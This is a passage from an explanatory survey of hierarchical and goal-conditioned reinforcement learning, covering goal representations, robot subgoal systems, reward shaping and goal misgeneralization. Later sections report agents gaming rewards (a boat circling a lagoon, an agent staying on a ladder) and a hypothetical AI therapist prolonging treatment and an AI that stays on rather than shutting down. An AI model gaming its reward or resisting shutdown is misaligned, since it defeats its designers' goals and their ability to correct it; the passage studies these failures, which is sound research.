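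On two puzzles with camera images, however, all the learned representations scored 0%, while a policy that received the original goal images scored 22% and 65%. That policy's network processes the current and goal images together. When the researchers had it process them separately, as it must when the goal is given as a vector, it also scored 0%. The failure therefore probably comes from processing the images separately, not from using distances.

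In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit of a goal representation comes from accurate distances. In simulated mazes, they replaced the learned goal vectors with exact distances from up to 256 landmarks. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact distances and one favoured the learned vectors.

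They then gave each maze cell a code of random numbers, which identifies the cell but carries no information about its location. In the large ant maze, success was 32% with random codes, 30% with exact distances and 32% with learned vectors. These policies seem to need little more than a way to identify the goal. Random codes misrepresent distances but never give two cells the same vector, so the result is consistent with merging goals doing more harm than misjudging distances.

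Using the same random codes for the agent's current position instead of the goal made a difference of about 40 percentage points. Adding sine and cosine functions of the agent's coordinates to its observations raised success from 32% to 84%, without giving it any information about the maze layout. The network apparently had more trouble telling nearby agent positions apart than identifying the goal. Sakib and colleagues tested this only with numerical observations, and the benefit did not carry over to tasks where a robot handles objects.

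### What happens when two subgoals look alike

The effect of a mix-up depends on how the agent uses its vectors. A low-level policy that learns by imitation is trained on different actions paired with the same vector, so it reproduces a mixture of them. In the doorway example, a policy with four possible moves would choose randomly between right and down. A policy that outputs a continuous direction and can represent only one preferred direction might aim between the two and walk into the corner.

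If the low-level reward depends on how similar the current vector is to the subgoal's, the robot can earn the full reward in the wrong place, and the high-level policy may choose its next subgoal as if the robot had arrived. Such a resemblance can strongly attract an agent, as it did the maze agents that made detours through states with the goal's vector. In a graph planner, the same mistake creates a false shortcut.

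The agent may not detect these errors, because it measures its progress with the same faulty vectors. Designers therefore have to check the representation against something else, such as the actual number of steps or the actions in the recordings.

### Finding the fault before deployment

The Sokoban network shows that high accuracy during contrastive training does not guarantee that a representation groups the right states. A better test ranks the states in unseen trajectories by the number of steps to the end and by the distance between vectors, then compares the two rankings. The CRTR paper reports this test on 96 short training runs in each of three puzzle settings. Agreement between the rankings predicted success well, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.90. On recordings of a robot hand, the correlation between the rankings was above 0.9 for CRTR and 0.5 to 0.8 for ordinary contrastive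 learning.

Sakib and colleagues used a similar measure in their mazes and found that it barely predicted success. They added increasing noise to the exact distances until the ranking of distant goals was partly reversed, but the correlations with success were only 0.21 to 0.27 and could have been due to chance. The results probably differ because the puzzle agents choose moves by comparing distances, while the maze policies only receive the goal vector as an input. The ranking test is therefore most useful for agents that plan with distances.

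For an agent that passes subgoal vectors to a policy, the test with correct subgoals is more informative. If the low-level policy fails even with correct subgoals, the high-level policy's choice of subgoals cannot be the cause. A designer can then train two low-level policies, one with the subgoal vectors and one with the full subgoals, and compare how well they predict actions in new recordings. If both are well trained, the difference between their average log-losses is an estimate of I(A; G | S, Z), the information about actions that the subgoal vectors lose.

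An average can hide a rare but serious mix-up, so it is also worth searching for pairs of subgoals with nearly identical vectors and checking whether the recordings show different actions for them. This check only works for subgoals that appear in the recordings. If the charger stood in the B–C doorway in all of them, a representation that does not distinguish the charger from the doorway would still pass.

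## Subgoals in robot learning

In most of the experiments so far, a simulator gave the agent exact positions, so a subgoal could be a list of coordinates. A robot in a kitchen has only camera images and readings from its joints. Its high-level policy has to describe the next step in a form the low-level policy can act on. Designers have used target poses for the hand, images of the scene a few seconds ahead, points or paths drawn on the camera view, latent vectors from a network, and short instructions in words.

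### What each kind of subgoal leaves out

Suppose the next step is to open a fridge door.

| Subgoal | What the low-level policy needs | What a person can check | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose of the hand | A controller that moves the hand to a position and angle | Where the hand should go | What should happen to the door |
| Image of the scene | Training on pairs of current and later images | Whether the scene looks right | Force, weight and anything out of view |
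| Point or path on the camera view | Training that links marks on an image to arm movements | The intended route | Depth and grip, unless the designer adds them |
| Latent vector | Training on vectors from the same encoder | Very little without a decoder | Whatever the encoder discards |
| Words | Recordings with written descriptions | The intended step | How to carry it out |

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a fridge to explain why its robots receive images as well as words. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the hand should grasp the handle, but an image can show it. The view from the wrist shows the grip best, and a view from further back shows where the objects should end up, so the system generates a subgoal image for each of up to three cameras.

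Subgoal images take a lot of computation to generate. A set of them takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, while the policy computes its next movements in at most 0.13 seconds on one. Using a latent vector instead avoids generating an image, but an engineer can't look at the vector to see what the robot is about to attempt. For this reason, the prediction network in *PRIME W0* (2026) produces a full camera frame, which the policy encodes like any other image. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) considers two ways of feeding a subgoal image to the policy and chooses the one that preserves pixel-level detail over one that passes on a coarser summary.

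### SuSIE: a subgoal made by editing the camera image

Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, introduced an influential image-subgoal system called SuSIE, short for Subgoal Synthesis via Image Editing. It works as follows:

1. The researchers start with InstructPix2Pix, a network that edits a picture according to a written instruction and has already learned from large numbers of internet images.
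2. They train it further on about 45,000 robot recordings and 75,000 video clips of people handling objects, all with written descriptions. Each example pairs a frame with one from a set range of steps later, and the network learns to turn the first into the second.
3. They train a separate low-level policy on about 60,000 robot recordings. It receives the current image and a later image from the same recording, and learns to imitate the recorded action. It receives no words.
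4. On the robot, the image network edits the current camera view into a subgoal. The policy pursues it for a fixed number of steps, and the network then makes a new subgoal from the new view, whether or not the robot has reached the old one.

The clips of people contain no robot actions, so they could not train the low-level policy, but the image network can learn from them how unfamiliar objects look when someone moves them. HIQL's high-level policy can also learn from video because its training does not require actions.

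Black and colleagues tested SuSIE on a real robot arm with nine tasks in three tabletop scenes. They compared it with two policies that have the same design as SuSIE's low-level policy, one given the instruction in words and the other a photograph of the finished task. They also tested RT-2-X, a much larger model that turns images and instructions directly into actions and was trained on over 1.1 million robot recordings. The table gives average success rates in percent.

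| Scene | Words, no subgoals | Photograph of the finished task | RT-2-X | SuSIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar table and objects | 63 | 83 | 43 | 87 |
| Bell pepper, new background | 20 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| New table, some new objects | 18 | 78 | 75 | 88 |

Comparing SuSIE with a policy given a real photograph of the goal best tests the subgoals themselves. That policy doesn't need to interpret an instruction or rely on a generated image, so SuSIE's only advantage is that its targets are nearer. Nearer targets raised success with the bell pepper from 5% to 50%. The pepper is light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper, so the hand has to approach it precisely, and the generated images showed a suitable pose.

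In the other two scenes, SuSIE's lead over the photograph was only 4 to 10 points. For one task, putting an eggplant in a pot, the photograph did better, scoring 100% against SuSIE's 70%. Every rate for a single task is a multiple of 10%, which suggests there were few trials, so the small differences may be due to chance.

The video clips of people also helped. Without them, success fell from 50% to 30% with the bell pepper and from 88% to 80% in the third scene. The quality of the generated pictures fell more than the success rate did, with invented objects appearing in the background, but the policy often succeeded anyway. Black and colleagues suggest that the policy attends mainly to the gripper and the target object.

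They also point out a weakness in the design. Because the image network and the policy learn separately, the network can propose states that the recordings show to be reachable but the policy is not skilled enough to reach. In their experience, the low-level policy often limited the whole system. A learned temporal distance could in principle reject subgoals that are too far away, although its estimates might be unreliable for generated images.

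### What has replaced SuSIE

π0.7 uses the same basic recipe with larger networks. Its image generator starts from BAGEL, an image model with 14 billion parameters, and a policy with about 5 billion parameters chooses the movements. This policy can take words, images or both, because Ai and colleagues randomly removed parts of its input during training. The system makes new images whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

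SuSIE's policy was trained only on real images but had to follow generated ones. Ai and colleagues reduced this mismatch by adding generated subgoals to the training data. They also found that training was much faster with subgoal images, because the policy only has to infer which movement leads from one image to the next. They included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples.

Whether the subgoal images help depends on the task. All the recordings of one task showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. When Ai and colleagues asked the robot to do the reverse, the images were critical to success. They also helped with indirect requests, such as one for "the object I would use to eat soup". But they made little difference in short new tasks such as spinning a desk fan or wiping headphones.

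In one test, a policy that had learned folding only from recordings of smaller, lighter arms controlled a pair of large industrial arms to fold a shirt. With subgoal images, it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the large arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded 81% of the time. The images improved the robot's folding, perhaps because they show a workable grip for the new arms.

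Other recent systems plan with generated video. In *PILOT* (2026), a network generates a video of the whole task, and the program takes evenly spaced frames as subgoals. A second network predicts the effects of possible actions, and the robot uses these predictions to look for actions that lead to the next frame. *World-action models* generate a short video of the future together with the actions, so the video serves as an implicit plan.

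The low-level policies in SuSIE and π0.7 learn by imitation, without a contrastive critic or a learned temporal distance. Their results support using nearby subgoals on real robots, but they don't show that contrastive representations would work there. In the tests of C-Slerp and the interpolation formula, no physical robot followed the waypoints.

### Subtasks in words

Many current systems use short instructions, often called *subtasks*, as subgoals. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, generates the next subtask. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which produces robot movements instead, carries it out. In π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, one model does both. According to *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it first predicts a subtask and then uses it to generate continuous movements.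 Google DeepMind (2025) divided the work between two models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans, estimates progress and writes an instruction for each step, and Gemini Robotics 1.5 carries it out. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), a vision-language model also writes the subtasks, but a policy based on video prediction carries them out.

In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on household tasks lasting up to 12 minutes. At each step, the high-level policy receives the overall task, the current camera images, the previous subtask and a written memory of what the robot has done. It updates the memory and states a subtask, which the low-level policy turns into a short sequence of movements. The high-level policy then uses the new images to either repeat the subtask or move on to the next one. The low-level policy was trained on about 40,000 hours of real-world recordings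 and then on demonstrations of each task.

If the high-level policy's confidence is low, the system can run a search before choosing a subtask. The high-level policy generates several candidate subtasks, and an image model generates the view from the robot's head camera that should follow each one. Another model scores these views, and the search continues from the best of them. A final model takes the remaining plans as input and outputs the subtask. The generated images only help to choose the subtask's text and are never passed to the low-level policy, unlike in SuSIE, where the low-level policy uses the generated image as its goal.

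The table shows the number of successes in ten trials on real robots. The low-level policy is the same throughout each row.

| Task | Steps | Whole instruction at once | Subtasks and memory | Subtasks, memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 25 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Prepare ingredients | 14 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Cook tomato and egg | 22 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Make milk tea | 13 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Arrange four books by height | 3 | – | 6 | 9 |

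On the first four tasks, the high-level policy raised the total from 11 to 18 successes out of 40. A difference of this size could be due to chance. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the subtasks, because the high-level policy adds a memory as well. Four of the seven extra successes came from the cooking task, where the hard part was adding salt. Salt hardly changes how the food looks, so a policy without a record of earlier steps tended to add it twice or leave it out. A memory would help with this even if the robot didn't divide the task into subtasks.

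Search raised the total from 16 to 23 out of 30 on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. The book task improved most, since the right order of swaps depends on the starting arrangement. For starting arrangements outside the training data, the high-level policy chose the correct next swap 50% of the time without search and 74% with it. Generating several options and picking the one with the best predicted image reached 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from looking further ahead and from the final model.

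All the success rates for SuSIE, π0.7 and τ0-VLA come from their developers. Cai and colleagues also tested π0.5 on the first four tasks and counted 9 successes in 40 trials, but this is a competitor's measurement. They gave π0.5 the whole instruction at once, without a separate high-level policy, so the result does not show how well it could perform when given subtasks.

A practical advantage of expressing subtasks in words is that a person can supply them. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when given only the overall task, but it did much better when someone told it each step, such as "pick up the sweet potato". Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.7, then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train a high-level policy to generate the steps without help. On five new tasks, Ai and colleagues found that robots with a high-level policy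 trained this way did about as well as robots with a human coach. The low-level policy needed no new demonstrations, so in these cases the robot could already make the necessary movements and lacked only the right sequence of subgoals.

### How subgoals fail on physical robots

#### Images of things that cannot happen

A generated image can show an object that isn't there or a hand position the arm cannot reach. Such errors are more likely when a network generates a whole video. Black and colleagues built their own version of UniPi, an earlier method that generates a full video and then works out the actions between its frames. Their version succeeded in at most 10% of attempts on any of their nine real tasks, and they attribute the failures to frames that were inconsistent with each other. SuSIE avoids some of these errors by generating a single image at a time and leaving the movement in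 between to the policy.

*PILOT* uses a separate network to check the actions, so the video doesn't have to be one a robot could follow exactly. The video's frames can still be unreachable or badly timed. For instance, if the program takes evenly spaced frames, one may show the hand just before it closes on a cup and the next the cup already in the air, with no subgoal for the grasp.

#### Subtasks that end too early

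*Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes a failure it calls *task-incomplete imagination*, in which the generated video looks plausible and matches the predicted actions but leaves out the change that would complete the subtask. For example, the video might show a robot pushing a drawer most of the way in and then withdrawing its hand. Checking the video against the actions would not reveal the problem, because both contain the same omission.

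A written memory can cause a similar mistake. If a shirt falls out of the gripper on the way to the laundry basket but the memory lists it as delivered, the next subtask will be wrong even if the robot performs it perfectly. Cai and colleagues deliberately corrupted memories in the training data so that some lagged behind the robot's real progress and others ran ahead of it. The high-level policy learned to correct these errors from the camera images. The images can reveal a shirt on the floor, but they are little help in telling whether food has already been salted.

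#### The right appearance without the right contact

A gripper that holds a pepper firmly can look the same on camera as one that barely touches it, so an image subgoal may not specify how hard to squeeze. The subtask "pick up the pepper" doesn't specify this either, so in both cases the low-level policy has to determine the force.

The remaining failures in these systems often involve contact. In SuSIE's third scene, nearly all of them were missed grasps or dropped objects rather than misunderstood instructions. When τ0-VLA made milk tea, it usually completed most of the steps and then failed to attach the lid or insert the straw. Adding subtasks and memory left it at five successes out of ten. Search raised that to seven, but better subtasks alone cannot make the hand more precise.

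#### Errors that accumulate

Long tasks require very reliable steps. If all 25 steps of the room-cleaning task had the same chance of success and the robot could not recover from a mistake, it would have to get each step right 97.3% of the time to succeed in half its attempts. A robot can therefore complete most of a task on average and still fail often. Given the whole instruction, τ0-VLA earned 93% of the available progress points on the room-cleaning task but succeeded in only four of ten trials.

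Steps also affect one another. When SuSIE followed five instructions in a row in a simulated test, it completed the first 87% of the time, the first two 69%, the first three 49%, the first four 38% and all five 26%. If each instruction had an independent 87% chance of success, it would have completed all five about half the time. It did worse probably because each instruction starts from the position the previous one left, which may be unlike anything in the training data. In the ingredients task, most of τ0-VLA's failures began with picking up, cracking or stirring the egg, and an early mistake there made several later steps impossible.

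Some developers now test whether the high-level model notices such problems. Google DeepMind (2026) measures whether its newer system, Gemini Robotics 2, can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when uncertain. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* adds that the planning model can stop a humanoid robot when someone comes close and resume once the area is clear. The developer ran these tests itself. A model that judges feasibility from camera images would also have trouble detecting a weak grip before the object falls.

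## When training rewards a subgoal as if it were the goal

An agent can perceive its surroundings correctly and move precisely, yet never finish its task if an intermediate state yields more reward than the goal. Designers usually create this problem by accident when they add rewards for partial progress, because an agent rewarded only for success learns slowly.

### Bonuses for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because each lap earned reward on the half that led towards the goal and brought no penalty on the other half.

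OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after each hit, and circled there instead of finishing the race. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

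In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the bicycle problem to a row of positions that ends at the goal. Each move earns −1, except the move that reaches the goal, which earns 100. If each earlier move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forwards and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent can repeat these two moves until it has earned more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

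The agent profits because it keeps the bonus when it goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, presented a form of bonus that avoids this, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

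so moving to a better state earns a bonus and moving back costs about as much. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a trajectory of T moves from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the trajectory is a loop, s_T is the same state as s₀ and the total is −(1 − γᵀ)Φ(s₀). Without discounting this is zero, so the bonuses around a loop cancel exactly. With discounting, a small remainder is left, but it gives no advantage in the long run. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the total approaches −Φ(s₀) on every endless trajectory, whatever route the agent takes. For tasks that end, designers can get the same result by giving every final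 state a potential of zero.

The table uses the earlier example of the robot in a doorway three moves from its charger. With γ = 0.9, it compares the earlier bonus of 0.2 for every entry into a doorway with a potential of 0.2 at the doorway and zero elsewhere.

| Added reward | Value of stepping out and back in forever | Value of going on to the charger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 for each entry | 0.95 | 0.73 |
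| Potential of 0.2 at the doorway | −0.2 | 0.53 |

The potential lowers both values by 0.2, so continuing remains better by 0.73. For many algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as using it as the first guess at the values, which the agent can later correct from experience.

Ng and colleagues also showed that no other added reward is safe in every environment. According to Jenner and colleagues, this remains true even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. Other added rewards can still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know enough about that environment to be sure.

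Potentials can reward subgoals too. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to pick up four flags in a fixed order and then go to a goal. The potential was −(4.5 − n)/5 × t, where n is the number of flags the agent has and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t = 20, each flag raises the potential by 4. The agent cannot collect this bonus twice because the state records which flags it already has.

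The ideal potential is the optimal value function. Every state's optimal value then becomes zero, and the agent only has to pick the action with the best immediate reward. But designers seldom know the values in advance, and many don't use potentials at all. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has relied on direct bonuses without this guarantee. In its tests, potentials sped up learning only marginally, though the results depended less on the size of the bonus than they did with direct bonuses.

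### Confusing reward with value

The value function makes an excellent potential but can make a disastrous reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an environment of three states:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step and then enters the instrumental state.
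- In the *instrumental state*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the goal state.
- In the *goal state*, the reward is M, a large number. The agent then returns to the common state.

The designer wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move on. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 20. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. The cycle earns a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, so the intended policy averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step.

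Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 1 in the instrumental state because the agent has to pass through it. The intended policy earns an average proxy reward of 21/102 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1. An agent that maximises the proxy reward therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

The same mistake is harmless if the agent can leave the common state more easily.

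| Average reward per step | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, intended policy | 21/102 (0.21) | 21/17 (1.24) |
| Proxy reward, staying in the instrumental state | 1 | 1 |
| True reward, intended policy | 19/102 (0.19) | 19/17 (1.12) |
| True reward, staying in the instrumental state | −1 | −1 |

If the proxy reward in the instrumental state is x and the other two rewards are correct, staying is better when x is above εM/(1 + ε). This threshold is 0.198 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. The damage jumps at the threshold instead of growing gradually with the error. At ε = 0.01, an agent trained with x = 0.19 behaves perfectly, while one trained with x = 0.20 gets the worst possible result.

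Marklund and colleagues explain this jump with geometry. A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state. The achievable shares form a triangle whose corners are staying in the common state, staying in the instrumental state and cycling through all three states. For any reward function, at least one corner is optimal. When ε is small, no policy can spend much time in the goal state, so the triangle is nearly flat. A small change in the rewards can then make a different corner optimal.

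#### A definition of conflation

To describe such errors in general, Marklund and colleagues define a proxy reward r̂ as *conflating* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive number c, any number k and a β above 0 and up to 1. Here r is the true reward and V is the value under the best policy, calculated as the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the long-run average from each. The numbers c and k are there because rescaling a reward or adding a constant does not change which policy is best. The *degree of conflation*, β, gives the share of value in the mixture.

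With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, the rewards of the three states are 0, −1 and 20. With the common state's value set to zero, their values are 0, 18.6 and 19.8. The instrumental state is worth almost as much as the goal state because the long wait is over and the large reward is one move away. At β = 0.1, the proxy rewards are 0, 0.96 and 19.98, nearly the same as in the mistaken design. A β of about 0.06 is enough to make the agent stay in the instrumental state, compared with about 0.13 when ε = 1/15.

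Their first theorem states that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof requires ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For β = 0.1, this means ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the example fails at M = 20. When M is large and ε small, the critical degree is roughly ε + 1/M, so less conflation is enough to cause failure when the goal is rarer and more valuable.

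The paper calls this result "severe misalignment", meaning only that no policy could do worse in this environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, argues that the worst case is a poor standard for catastrophe. It instead compares an agent's performance with what would have happened without the agent, and with an outcome unrelated to human preferences. If the system would otherwise have remained in the common state, an average of −1 is harmful, but the three-state example doesn't show whether the harm is catastrophic.

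The result also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Marklund and colleagues use the average reward over unlimited time. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the instrumental state has a proxy value of 10 and moving on is worth about 20, so the mistaken reward does no damage. At 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving on about 41, so the agent stays. A short-sighted agent moves on to take the large reward because it gives little weight to the long wait that follows.

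### Learning the wrong reward from human choices

Designers also learn rewards from people's choices. A person compares two short recordings of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program then looks for a reward function that explains the choices. The standard method assumes that people choose the recording with the higher total reward. If r̂ is the learned reward, it models the chance that someone picks the first recording as

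σ(Σr̂ − Σr̂′)

where the sums run over the states in the first and second recordings and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). But people also consider what a situation leads to. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she only wants to stay healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. The choice alone does not distinguish the two cases.

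To model such choices, they add the value of the state in which each recording ends:

σ(Σr + V(end) − Σr′ − V(end′))

Suppose a person compares two one-move recordings that both start in the common state. The first ends in the instrumental state, and the second stays in the common state. The person nearly always picks the first, because the instrumental state's value is 18.6 higher than the common state's. The standard method attributes this preference to reward, so it estimates that the instrumental state's reward is 18.6 higher.

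The second theorem covers the general case. If every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the program has unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example, an agent trained on that reward earns 18.6 per step by staying in the instrumental state and about 0.38 by following the intended policy.

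The third theorem shows that this failure occurs whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only 1.01 at ε = 0.01 and 1.08 at ε = 1/15. The setting in which the hand-made error was harmless therefore does not prevent this failure. The theorem covers only single moves. With longer recordings, the learned reward would mix reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too.

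A learning method could avoid the error by using the correct model of choice and estimating reward and value separately. Marklund and colleagues doubt that the two can ever be separated perfectly, and conflating them even slightly may cause failure.

People sometimes judge how good an action was compared with the best one available, a quantity called the *optimal advantage*. Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward is harmless, since it equals the expected true reward plus potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential. But Marklund and colleagues note that when Knox and colleagues (2024) trained agents on approximations of it, the agents did poorly in several environments.

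### Examples outside the three-state model

The three-state environment is so sensitive because the agent cannot visit the most rewarding state often and can remain in a state that has high value but a reward well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments that have both properties, and they give several examples.

The only examples with real agents come from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. It can complete the level only once, because that ends the game, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely, and the trained agent did. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Marklund and colleagues add that a video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests conflation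 but doesn't prove it.

In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without making the arrest. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward also favoured near misses, which they treat as a separate problem.

The other examples are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, a patient resists a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer periods. If the reward comes from professionals' choices between transcripts, it probably favours short periods of resistance, because these lead to recovery. A cured patient leaves and provides no further reward, so the therapist could get more reward by arranging short exercises indefinitely. A provider could correct this once someone noticed, but another intermediate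 step might then cause the same problem.

The usual argument for why an AI system might resist shutdown is that it needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal. Marklund and colleagues describe a different case, in which the designer wants the system to shut down. If the reward conflates means and ends, the system is rewarded for the steps towards shutdown themselves, and it may stay on to repeat them.

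These examples illustrate the argument but do not show how common the problem is. The first theorem applies only to the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also say that their definition is probably too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Rewarding an intermediate step is not always a mistake, because it can greatly speed up learning. Research on evolved reward functions has found that they often include instrumental goals for this reason.

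### Incentives inside a two-level agent

A two-level agent seems to have the same error by design, because its low-level policy is rewarded for pursuing subgoals rather than for completing the task. Marklund and colleagues do not discuss such agents, but their analysis helps explain why the design usually works.

One safeguard is that the low-level policy stops pursuing a subgoal as soon as the high-level policy sets another, whereas the reward for the instrumental state in the three-state example is permanent. Another is that a high-level policy trained only on the task reward, like HIRO's, gets no reward for setting a subgoal that doesn't lead to task reward.

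Short commitments limit how much reward the agent can lose on each subgoal. Suppose a high-level policy in the three-state example sets the instrumental state as the subgoal, and the low-level policy keeps the agent there until it receives a new one. If the commitment lasts k steps, the agent loses k in reward while it stays, then gains 20 by moving on. The total is 10 when k = 10, but −5 when k = 25. In the second case, a high-level policy trained on the true reward would learn to avoid the subgoal, even though the route to the goal leads through it. Letting the high-level policy interrupt as soon as the agent arrives would remove the wait.

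These safeguards fail if the high-level policy also earns a reward for reaching subgoals, which a designer might add to discourage impossible targets. Suppose reaching a subgoal earns 0.2, completing the task earns 1 and ends the episode, and rewards lose a tenth of their value with every high-level decision. Finishing at once is worth 1.2, while setting one easy subgoal after another forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The high-level policy would then choose targets right next to the agent and never finish. HAC's penalty for missed subgoals is less risky because an agent cannot accumulate reward by avoiding it, but a very large penalty could make the high-level policy too cautious.

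A task reward that treats a means as an end causes the same failure. If the instrumental state earns a proxy reward of 1, the high-level policy is rewarded for repeatedly selecting it, and the low-level policy will keep the agent there. A hierarchy protects the agent from the low-level policy's narrow reward, but it cannot correct a flawed task reward.

The low-level reward can also favor waiting near the subgoal over reaching it within a single commitment. Suppose the reward at each step is 1 minus a tenth of the distance to the subgoal, and the commitment ends on arrival. A low-level policy that waits one cell away for 25 steps earns 22.5, while one that goes straight in earns 1 for the last step. HIRO avoids this incentive because its reward is negative everywhere except at the subgoal, where it is zero. Rewarding each reduction in distance and penalizing each increase equally would also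 remove the incentive, since this is potential-based shaping without discounting.

Committing to a subgoal for only a short time limits how long the low-level policy pursues it, but not what the policy does on the way. If the low-level policy's reward depends only on its distance to the doorway, it is not penalized for knocking over a vase. If the task reward penalizes this, the high-level policy can learn to choose another route. But it cannot direct the low-level policy to go through the same doorway more carefully if subgoals specify only a position.

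## When a subgoal outlives its purpose

An agent can also keep pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful, even when its reward is correct. A key is worth picking up only if there is a locked chest for it to open. If training never includes a spare key, the agent can earn its reward without learning when to stop collecting keys. This is a form of goal misgeneralization, the same error made by the robot that went to an empty doorway after someone had moved its charger.

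### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in agents trained with deep reinforcement learning. They define it as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal there, at least after a little extra training or prompting. Their definition does not require the network to represent a goal.

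One of their examples shows both this failure and plain incompetence in the same agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training it often had a partner that visited them correctly, so following the partner was a good way to find out the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is incompetence. When they gave it a partner that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent skilfully followed the partner around the obstacles and lost more and more reward. It did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received.

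The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The end of the level was only where the coin used to be, not a means of getting it in the way that a key is a means of opening a chest. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

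### Keys with nothing left to open

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful, using a maze game that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent collects keys by walking into them, and each chest it opens uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

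The training mazes never contain a useless key. Suppose a maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. Each opening uses one of each, so there are always 5 more closed chests than unused keys. "Collect every key" and "collect a key if a chest needs it" therefore lead to the same actions throughout training. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, only the first rule leads the agent to keep collecting keys after the fifth.

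The trained agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. The game displays the keys the agent already has in a corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent got distracted by them and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them, leaving chests unopened.

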